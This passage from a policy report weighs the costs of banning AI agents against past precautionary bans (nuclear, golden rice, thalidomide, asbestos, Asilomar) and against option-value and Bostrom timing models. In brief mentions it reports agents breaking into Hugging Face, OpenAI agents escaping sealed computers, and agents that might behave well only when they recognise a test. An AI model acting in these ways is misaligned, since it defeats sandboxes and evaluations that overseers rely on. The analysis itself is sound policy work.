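In 2017, before anyone had this evidence, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND modeled how many lives would be lost by holding driverless cars back until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
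|---|---|---|
| **Cars go on sale** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety when introduced** | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| **Time until they drive 80% of all miles** | 40 years | 30 years |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve as they drive and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Buyers adopt them faster in the late scenario because they are better from the start, but this doesn't make up for the 20-year delay, and waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every one and in the near term in most.

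The model assumes that cars get safer mainly by driving more, and that the public tolerates their early mistakes. Kalra was less sure of the second assumption, and warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and cost more lives than waiting. Something like this has happened to individual companies. Teoh and colleagues describe how two crashes helped to shut down the driverless programs of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise, whose car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Kalra therefore favored a point somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her spouse co-founded a company that develops self-driving vehicles, which RAND disclosed and said had not influenced the work.)

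Driverless cars arrived as taxis in a few cities, rather than going on general sale in 2020 as in the scenarios. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have over 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets, so on those streets a regulator no longer has to choose between allowing cars early and waiting for them to be nearly perfect.

Opponents of a ban could apply the model's logic to agents, which also improve with use and would stop improving that way under a ban. But in the model, the worst an early car can do is crash. Its maker can then recall the software, as Waymo did in 2026. The model includes no chance that one early car does irreversible damage to the whole country, the kind of failure supporters of a ban fear from advanced agents.

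### Mathematics and science

Agents have produced their most impressive results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. The agents proved that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof.

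This work depended heavily on autonomy. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total. If each agent had paused once an hour for a person to spend one minute approving its next step, the approvals would have taken one person about seven years of full-time work. People could have approved the overall plan instead, but the agents would still have chosen nearly all the steps.

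The proof's practical value is much harder to state. Engineers have used these equations for more than a century without knowing the answer, and they will probably design planes next year much as they do now. A ban that delayed the proof by ten years would have deprived mathematicians of a result they value greatly, but it is hard to name anyone it would have made poorer or sicker.

Results in biology are closer to practical use, but the evidence of their value is weaker. Anthropic said in September that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CNN reports that credit for this result is also disputed, because a team in Copenhagen had similar unpublished work (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).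 As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. They might become a medical tool, or they might never be used, like many other natural systems that biologists have catalogued.

The Copenhagen researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the result depended less on autonomy than readers might assume from the number of agents.

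The disputes matter for estimating the harm of a ban as well as for awarding prizes. If another team was close to the same result, a ban on the agents would have delayed it only until that team published. For the enzymes, that delay might have been months. But Buckmaster and the Copenhagen team had used AI themselves, so a broad enough ban could have slowed them too.

### Finding weaknesses before attackers do

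In July 2026, an Anthropic model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the flaw. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

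The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far beyond any computer, to 2⁶⁴, which a rich government could carry out.

The discovery's value was in preventing future harm, since nobody was using HAWK yet and there were no existing messages to protect. If someone had found the flaw ten years later, banks and governments might have had to replace the method in millions of devices, and an attacker who found it first could have forged signatures in the meantime. The amount of harm prevented is a guess, because other experts might have caught the flaw before HAWK became a standard.

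It is also uncertain how much the work depended on autonomy, because a researcher was involved throughout. But if the model had needed approval before each calculation, the work would have taken far more than 60 hours and left the researcher little time for anything else.

Benefit and danger are hardest to separate in security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on the same general skill of finding and exploiting weaknesses. A law forbidding AI to have this skill would give up discoveries like this one. If the law allows it, the public must rely on developers to keep their agents from attacking the wrong targets, which several developers failed to do in 2026.

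### Software and office work

Software is the most common use of agents, but its benefits are hard to measure. The clearest estimate of what coding agents have achieved comes from METR, which attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models to AI. Companies regard this as a benefit, but supporters of a ban would count it as a harm because they see it as the beginning of recursive self-improvement and one of the main reasons to act.

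For paid work more generally, the best measure is the Remote Labor Index. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that customers once paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

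An agent that fails more than half the time can still save money if checking its work is cheap. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a project. A customer could first run an agent for $50, spend $100 worth of time checking the result, and hire the professional only if it isn't good enough.

| Agent's success rate | Average cost of trying the agent first | Compared with hiring the professional |
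|---|---|---|
| **2.5%** | $1,125 | $125 more |
| **21%** | $940 | $60 less |
| **41.3%** | $737 | $263 less |

At these invented prices, trying an agent first went in 13 months from wasting money to saving a quarter of the cost. If checking cost $400 instead, the customer would still lose money at 41.3%. The calculation also depends on the customer recognizing bad work, which someone who hires a specialist can't always do.

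The amount of useful work a ban would stop depends more on how fast agents are improving than on their present score. A ban passed in October 2025 would have seemed to stop almost no freelance work. People would now be missing a tool that can do two projects in five, and the loss would grow each year if agents continued to improve.

AI agents are much less successful at harder office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. Measured against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their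 own output to better work by people. However, two models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

These results are compatible with the Remote Labor Index. A freelance project comes with instructions and a clear product, such as a finished video or a set of drawings, whereas Epoch AI's staff have to decide what is worth finding out. The agents' best results have come where someone can check the answer quickly and reliably. A computer can check a proof, and an attack on a signature scheme either works or doesn't. A research report can read well and still miss the point, and a reader may not notice without redoing the research.

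A ban on autonomy would also be less disruptive for work that a person has to correct anyway. Even if the law required people to approve each step, an analyst at Epoch AI could still ask a model for a draft and then fix it. The law would be more disruptive for tasks that an agent can finish overnight without supervision.

### Would a ban cost medical breakthroughs?

In response to the Sanders–Casar bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called a ban a profound mistake because more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs", advance research and lower costs for families. His statement gives no figures for these benefits.

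The claim is plausible for discovery, because agents can search databases, read thousands of papers and propose molecules much faster than people. The enzyme search is an example of what they can produce in 21 hours. But a new drug also has to go through laboratory work, trials in people and approval by a regulator before it becomes available to patients, and these steps often take longer than finding the molecule.

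Suppose scientists need five years to find a promising drug, and trials and approval take another eight. If agents cut the search to one year, discovery would be five times as fast, but patients would still wait nine years instead of 13. Even if agents found the drug instantly, patients would wait eight years. Much of that time is spent waiting to see whether the drug works in volunteers. More computing won't tell doctors in one year whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years.

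Four years is still a long time to someone who is ill, and agents might help find many drugs. ITIF could also argue that the largest gain would come from choosing better drugs to test. If better predictions raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would give doctors twice as many new treatments, even if no trial became shorter. Agents could also help recruit volunteers and prepare the documents that regulators require.

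All of this is a forecast. Castro describes AI's benefits as "already tangible" and many of its worst risks as speculative, but the medical benefit in the statement is also speculative, which doesn't make it unlikely. A person who accepts forecasts about cures can't reject forecasts about catastrophe simply because they are forecasts, and a supporter of a ban can't dismiss the cures for that reason either.

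The loss would also depend on what the law covered. Sanders and Casar aim at the most capable systems, so a hospital could keep using smaller, specialized ones. Their bill would lead to many deaths only if the breakthroughs required models it forbids. ITIF asserts that more capable models would help, but doesn't compare them with what researchers could do using the models that remained legal.

### Who would lose what

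The table ranks the uses by how well researchers have measured the benefit to recipients. "Needs autonomy" refers only to how people achieved the result, and a different kind of AI might also be able to achieve it.

| Use | Best evidence of benefit | Now or forecast | Needs autonomy | Strength of evidence | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driverless taxis** | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers | Now, on ordinary streets in some cities | Yes | Strong for Waymo; weak for other companies and for freeways | Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers |
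| **Freelance projects** | 41.3% of projects at least as good as a professional's | Now | Yes, as the index measures it | Good for quality; weak for money saved | Customers, especially small firms |
| **Mathematics** | Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours | Now | Largely | Very strong for the result; no measured practical value | Mathematicians, and perhaps later users |
| **Finding security flaws** | HAWK weakness found in 60 hours, before anyone relied on it | Now | Partly | Strong for the result; no measured savings | Anyone who relies on a flawed system |
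| **Biology** | New enzyme system found in 21 hours | Discovery now, use forecast | Partly | Moderate; function unknown | Biologists first, then perhaps patients |
| **New medicines** | No measured gain from agents in time or lives | Forecast | Unclear | Weak | Future patients |

Most proposed bans on advanced agents would restrict general-purpose models most, and the benefits of these models are either modest so far or impossible to express in lives or money. A ban would therefore be more likely to stop these benefits than the best-measured one.

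AI companies would also lose sales. A small business that uses an agent instead of hiring a freelancer for $1,000 would have to pay more, though the freelancer might welcome the law, as the drivers' unions in Massachusetts welcomed the end of the robotaxi plan. A blind person who can't drive might lose a way to travel alone, a loss that crash statistics don't measure. If the forecasts about medicine are right, future patients might lose the most.

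## What did earlier precautionary bans cost and save?

No country has banned AI agents, so nobody can measure the effects of a ban. Researchers have estimated the effects of several older restrictions on other technologies, some of which appear to have caused thousands of deaths and others to have prevented thousands. Each estimate depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without the restriction, and most disputes about the results are about that assumption.

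### Shutting nuclear reactors

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, nobody knew how likely another earthquake was to cause a similar disaster elsewhere in Japan. Operators stopped their reactors one after another for inspection, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

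*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared Japanese cities where electricity prices had risen by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if everyone else responded the same way.

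This estimate leaves out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuels, which would make the shutdown look worse. It also leaves out any accident that the shutdown prevented. Neidell and colleagues point out that the price increase killed more people than the Fukushima accident did, but the shutdown came after that accident, so the deaths should be weighed against the chance of a second one, which nobody can observe. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015 under stricter safety standards, so the shutdown worked much like a moratorium that lifts once a condition is met.

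Germany had less reason to fear earthquakes, but it immediately closed almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The researchers estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it from 1,100 additional deaths annually. That implies a value of at least $7.6 million per life, so the total depends on the value placed on a life as well as the number of deaths.

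Unlike the Japanese study, this one includes the accidents that closure might prevent. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the phase-out was worthwhile only if accidents were much likelier or costlier than the evidence suggests. At €500 billion per serious accident, the phase-out would pay for itself only if it prevented one every 60 to 170 years. In both countries, much of the harm came from what replaced nuclear power. If Germany could have replaced its reactors with wind and solar power immediately, the phase-out would have caused few deaths.

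### The delay of golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene in its grain, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but India required approval for genetically modified crops, and golden rice did not get it. Officials and campaigners worried that such crops might harm health or the environment.

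*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) treats this delay as a temporary ban and assumes that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. India was losing about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to early deaths and illness from vitamin A deficiency. Under pessimistic assumptions about how well it would work, the rice would have saved about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9%. Over ten years of delay, that adds up to about 2 million healthy years lost. The usual figure of 1.4 million is lower because it gives less weight to losses in later years.

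The date of 2002 is the weakest part of the calculation. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, found that breeders in the Philippines had spent over 14 years trying to put the trait into local varieties, and that the best results still yielded less than the same rice without it. They blame this difficulty, not campaigners, for keeping the rice from farmers. They later called the claim that golden rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). Indian breeders got dwarf plants with pale leaves and drastically reduced yields, because the added genes had landed in the middle of a gene the plant needed (Bollinedi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017, *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*).

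Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation also slowed the breeding. Where new genes land is partly luck, so breeders do best if they try many insertions at once and discard the bad ones. Regulators approve each insertion separately, and each approval is expensive, so breeders concentrated on a few and tried them one at a time. The Indian plants fit this explanation. A different insertion later worked much better. *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* reports that in field trials in 2015 and 2016, the new plants matched their ordinary parents on most traits and their yields did not differ significantly.

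Regulation probably delayed the rice by some years, but nobody knows how many. Under the pessimistic assumptions, India lost about 204,000 years of healthy life for each year of delay. The loss would be larger if the rice worked better than assumed, and smaller if other remedies improved during the delay. The Philippines reduced vitamin A deficiency among children from 40.1% in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008, after it introduced supplements, nutrition education and fortified food. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where such programs have not solved it.

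### What caution saved

In September 1960, an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had no evidence that it harmed unborn babies, but she thought the safety data were poor. Early in 1961, she also read a report of nerve damage in long-term users. The drug would have gone on sale automatically if the FDA had not objected within 60 days, so she kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. In November 1961, doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had these defects. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

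Nobody has a firm figure for how many American children the delay saved, but thousands is a reasonable guess. West Germany had several thousand affected babies, and the United States had about four times as many births. But Germans could buy the drug for four years, while American sales would have begun in 1961 and probably ended within a year. Americans lost little from the delay, since those who couldn't sleep could take other pills.

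Kelsey's delay worked partly because other countries allowed the drug. If every government had held it back, doctors would have had no European patients to learn from, and Kelsey might eventually have approved it. The scandal also led Congress to require proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year fell by more than half after that, so a full account of cautious licensing has to include good drugs that arrived late or never.

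The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. By 1965, researchers had linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but had not proved that it was the cause. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared some 34,000 people and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs. A ban in 1965 would still have come too late for many others, because the disease can appear decades after someone breathes in the fibres. The estimate does not subtract the cost of doing without asbestos, which builders valued because it resisted fire.

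Governments acted sooner on chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut production, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) credit the action since 1987 with avoiding 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract, citing the United Nations Environment Programme. Such figures come from models of a world without the treaty and cover many decades, so they are much less certain than a count of patients, but even a small fraction of them would be a very large benefit.

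### The search for false alarms

Critics of precaution have published long lists of health scares that they consider unfounded. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked these claims. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most from a few critics' publications.

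They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. They relied on international expert panels where they could, and otherwise on national agencies or journal articles. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and in about another third the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the dispute was about replacing one danger with another.

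Four cases remained. In 1976 the United States vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them died as a result. It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and in 1971 it planted extra corn to offset expected losses from a crop disease that did not return. The FDA was also slow to let companies irradiate food to kill germs, the only one of the four cases that resembles a ban on a technology.

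The original version of the review was *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that it classed highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. Acid rain shows how much the classification depends on the standard for calling a risk real. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the American research program they cite had found no known harm to most forests.

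The unsettled cases also make false alarms look rarer. Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones in this group partly because researchers had too little evidence about people who had used them for more than ten years. By that standard, a restriction on any new technology cannot count as a false alarm until people have used it for many years. If a third of the 88 cases were real risks and four were false alarms, then false alarms made up about one in eight of the settled cases, compared with one in 22 of all cases. If half of the unsettled cases later proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to about three in ten.

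A restriction can also do more harm than it prevents when the danger is real but small. Germany's nuclear phase-out would not count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because reactors can have accidents. They have a better reason for rejecting the critics' complaint about halted nuclear construction in the United States. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, mainly because of high costs and weak demand. Precaution therefore can't be blamed for all the coal that Americans burned afterwards.

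### Why lists of examples prove little

Apart from these problems, the review tests the critics' lists fairly well, but it cannot show how often precaution goes wrong. Hansen and Tickner would have needed a representative sample of precautionary rules to estimate that, rather than a collection of rules that critics dislike.

Supporters' lists have the same defect. Suppose a campaigner names ten real dangers that governments ignored. If governments ignored 20 warnings in all, half were correct, and ignoring them was reckless. If they ignored 1,000, only 1% were correct, and acting on all of them would have meant acting on 990 false alarms. The list of ten would be the same in either case. Every case in the first volume of *Late lessons* was a missed warning. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but they decided for themselves which were suitable and accepted none.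 In the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to "vested interests", so readers should not expect a neutral selection.

When a precaution works and nobody suffers much, it attracts little attention, so such cases rarely appear on either list. In the 1970s, for example, American officials learned that nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, can form chemicals that cause cancer. They kept nitrites legal but required lower levels and the addition of vitamin C or a similar chemical. The amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

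Researchers could avoid the problem by listing every serious warning made in, say, 1970, and only then checking what happened after each one. Even this method would miss any catastrophe that left no survivors, because nobody would be left to study it. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to how likely such catastrophes are.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some wanted to put genes from cancer-causing viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a modified bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

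In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. These involved giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or joining virus DNA to DNA that bacteria could copy. Other genetic research continued. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded rules. Researchers could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier work required sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines based on these rules in 1976 and later relaxed them.

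The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and nobody has measured what it cost. It probably delayed medicine only slightly, since the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, did not reach patients until 1982. No epidemic followed when the work resumed, and James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, later regretted signing. In hindsight, the alarm was largely false, but the pause did little harm.

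The pause could end because scientists had a way to make the experiments safer before they knew how dangerous the experiments were. Weakened bacteria limited the harm from a mistake, and researchers could then test the danger directly. In the late 1970s, for example, a team put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria under strict containment and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were much less infectious than the virus. The scientists who had called for the pause also wanted to resume their work, and most of them depended on a few public funders who could enforce the new rules.

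Not everyone took part in the voluntary pause. In the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly building a biological weapons program that would use genetic engineering. The Asilomar organizers had also left weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

### What carries over to AI agents

The cases differ in ways that affect both the cost of a restriction and the chance that it works.

| | Could people undo the feared harm? | Who had to comply | Ease of detecting violations | Learning during the restriction | Substitutes |
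|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Partly, over decades | A few utilities | Very easy | Moderate | Mostly fossil fuels, which also kill |
| **Golden rice** | Probably | Breeders, then farmers | Fairly easy, with a genetic test | Slow | Supplements and fortified food |
| **Thalidomide** | Not for the children affected | One company | Easy | Fast, from patients abroad | Other sedatives |
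| **Asbestos** | No, once people had breathed it in | Mines, factories and builders | Fairly easy | No early ban to learn from | Good for many uses |
| **Chlorofluorocarbons** | Slowly, over decades | A limited number of manufacturers | Fairly easy; the gases are measurable in the air | Fast | Good for most uses |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Perhaps not | A small number of laboratories | Hard in secret laboratories | Fast once graded work began | Older methods, for some research |
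| **AI agents** | Yes for most errors; no for a lasting loss of control | A few leading developers, but a great many users | Easier for large training runs than for use | Depends on what research the ban allows | Vary by use |

A pause on training the most capable models would resemble the biologists' pause of 1974 in that only a few groups could do the work. But the AI companies have customers and investors waiting, while the biologists had almost no products to sell. A ban on using agents would be more like a ban on asbestos after builders had already used it widely. It would affect far more people than a training pause, and many of them already have the software on their own computers.

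The nuclear cases show that legislators should ask what would replace the technology they ban. For most office work, the substitute for an agent is a person, who is slower and more expensive but doesn't pollute the air as the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power did. A broad ban that also stopped driverless cars would be closer to the German case, because the substitute would be human drivers, who crash more often.

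None of the measured cases involved a likely threat to human survival. The deaths in Germany are good evidence that a ban can do more harm than its supporters expect, but they can't show that banning very capable agents would be a mistake, because the danger prevented could be far greater than a reactor accident. The savings from restricting chlorofluorocarbons don't show that the warnings about agents are correct either, because scientists could measure the loss of ozone by 1987, while the chance of a takeover by agents is still a matter of opinion.

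The way the pause ended would be the hardest part of Asilomar to repeat. The biologists had a weakened strain of bacteria that would probably die if it escaped. A capable agent might also behave better because someone is testing it, which bacteria do not do. Researchers can restrict an agent's tools and run it on a sealed computer, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents found ways out of computers that the company had meant to seal.

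## When is waiting worth what it costs?

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 could resume them because they had found a way to limit the damage from a mistake. A pause on agents would also have to produce something new, such as better evidence about the danger or a way to reduce it. Several economists and a philosopher have built models that compare those gains with the benefits lost by waiting. Depending on the models' assumptions, the best choice is to go ahead at once, to wait some years, or never to build the technology.

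### The value of deciding later

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 with the example of developing wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still dam it later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Preserving the valley therefore has extra value if people may later learn that it matters more to them than they thought.

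Suppose agents yield benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, with a 10% chance that any use of them causes an irreversible loss of 150. Lawmakers can allow agents now, ban them permanently, or ban them for one period and then decide again.

| | If agents are safe (90%) | If agents are dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow agents now** | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| **Ban them permanently** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
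| **Ban them for one period, learn the truth, allow them only if safe** | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| **Ban them for one period, learn nothing, then allow them** | 10 | −140 | −5 |

The case for a moratorium depends on what people learn during it. A one-period ban that reveals the truth is the best choice, because it gives up half the benefit but removes all the danger. If the ban teaches nothing, lawmakers still face a 10% chance of disaster when it ends, with only one period of benefit left. Allowing agents would then lose 5 on average, so lawmakers would keep the ban and end up with 0, which is worse than if they had allowed agents at the start.

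Lawmakers would have to learn quite a lot during a one-period ban for it to be better than immediate use. If research will either show whether agents are safe or show nothing, its chance of success must be above 56%. If lawmakers instead rely on a safety test that every safe agent passes, the test must catch more than 71% of dangerous agents. That would be hard to achieve if Cohen and colleagues are right that a capable agent would behave well whenever it recognized a test.

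The best choice also depends on the chance of disaster. If it is below about 7%, immediate use is better than a one-period ban, even when the ban would reveal the truth, because the lost benefit outweighs the danger. If it is above about 13%, even a permanent ban is better than immediate use.

The condition for lifting a ban should therefore depend on what people have learned about safety, as in the public statement of October 2025, rather than on whether a new department is ready, as in S. 5493.

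Expecting to learn more can be a reason for caution, but in 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed that it can also justify taking more risk now, because people who will soon know more can adjust later. Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. The example above favors caution because nobody can adjust after the loss.

### Bostrom's argument for a short delay

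If advanced AI would cure diseases, waiting for it would mean more deaths as well as lost money. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If people die at a constant rate *m* per year, they can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Let *m*₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case, and let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone.

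1. Without superintelligence, a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality.
2. With it, a person has a 1 − *x* chance of surviving the launch and then expects *q*₁/*m*₁ years.
3. Launching therefore gives people more life on average if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀.
4. Rearranging, the launch is worthwhile if *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, launching superintelligence is worthwhile as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

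The 97% figure follows from the assumptions, however absurd it sounds. A successful launch makes every life 35 times as long, so a 3% chance of success gives slightly more years of life, on average, than a guaranteed ordinary lifespan.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls to *p*₀e⁻ᵏᵗ after *t* years, where *k* measures how fast research makes progress, and that life is equally good before and after the launch. When the chance has fallen to *p*, another year of waiting has these effects on the average person:

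- A chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, which costs *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years of expected life.
- A safer launch, which adds *kp*/*m*₁ years.
- The year itself, which adds 1.

The best time to launch is when the loss equals the two gains, so that *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ = *kp*/*m*₁ + 1. Solving for *p* gives the level of danger at which people should stop waiting:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

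If the danger starts at 50% and *k* is 0.1 a year, the average person loses 17.5 years of expected life and gains 71 from the first year of waiting. As research makes a launch safer, the loss from each further year grows and the gain shrinks. The two are equal when the danger has fallen to 19%, after a little over nine years. The table gives the best wait for other values.

| Safety progress (*k*) | Initial danger 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
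|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01 a year** | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| **0.1 a year** | No wait | 3 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| **0.5 a year** | 2 months | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |

If research reduces the danger at the slowest rate, people should go ahead with the launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of extinction, because ten years of research would lower that chance only to 45%. At the fastest rate, they should wait only briefly, because research soon makes the launch much safer. Long waits are best when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

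However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths annually, over three times the 62 million implied by 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom uses that rate because it produces the right average lifespan, but most people die when they are old, not at a steady rate throughout life. At the actual rate of about 0.75%, the same rule gives a wait of about 21 years in the 50% case, until the danger has fallen to 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between nine and 21 years.

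In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favors developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. His conclusion weighs against the immediate development bans that Sanders, Casar and others propose, but it supports a moratorium on deployment once a dangerous system exists.

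Another version of the model includes safety tests, and the best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 90% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 90% of the time. An agent that behaved well only because it recognized the test would pass much more often, so the tests would be less useful than in the model.

The benefit in all these versions comes from superintelligence, so they give no reason to oppose a ban on customer-service bots or ordinary coding agents unless the ban would also delay superintelligence.

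### Objections to Bostrom's assumptions

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's argument leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's own earlier work. Delay harms those who die waiting, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission and leaves the wider question for future work. Haggstrom replies that this disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the conclusion when challenged.

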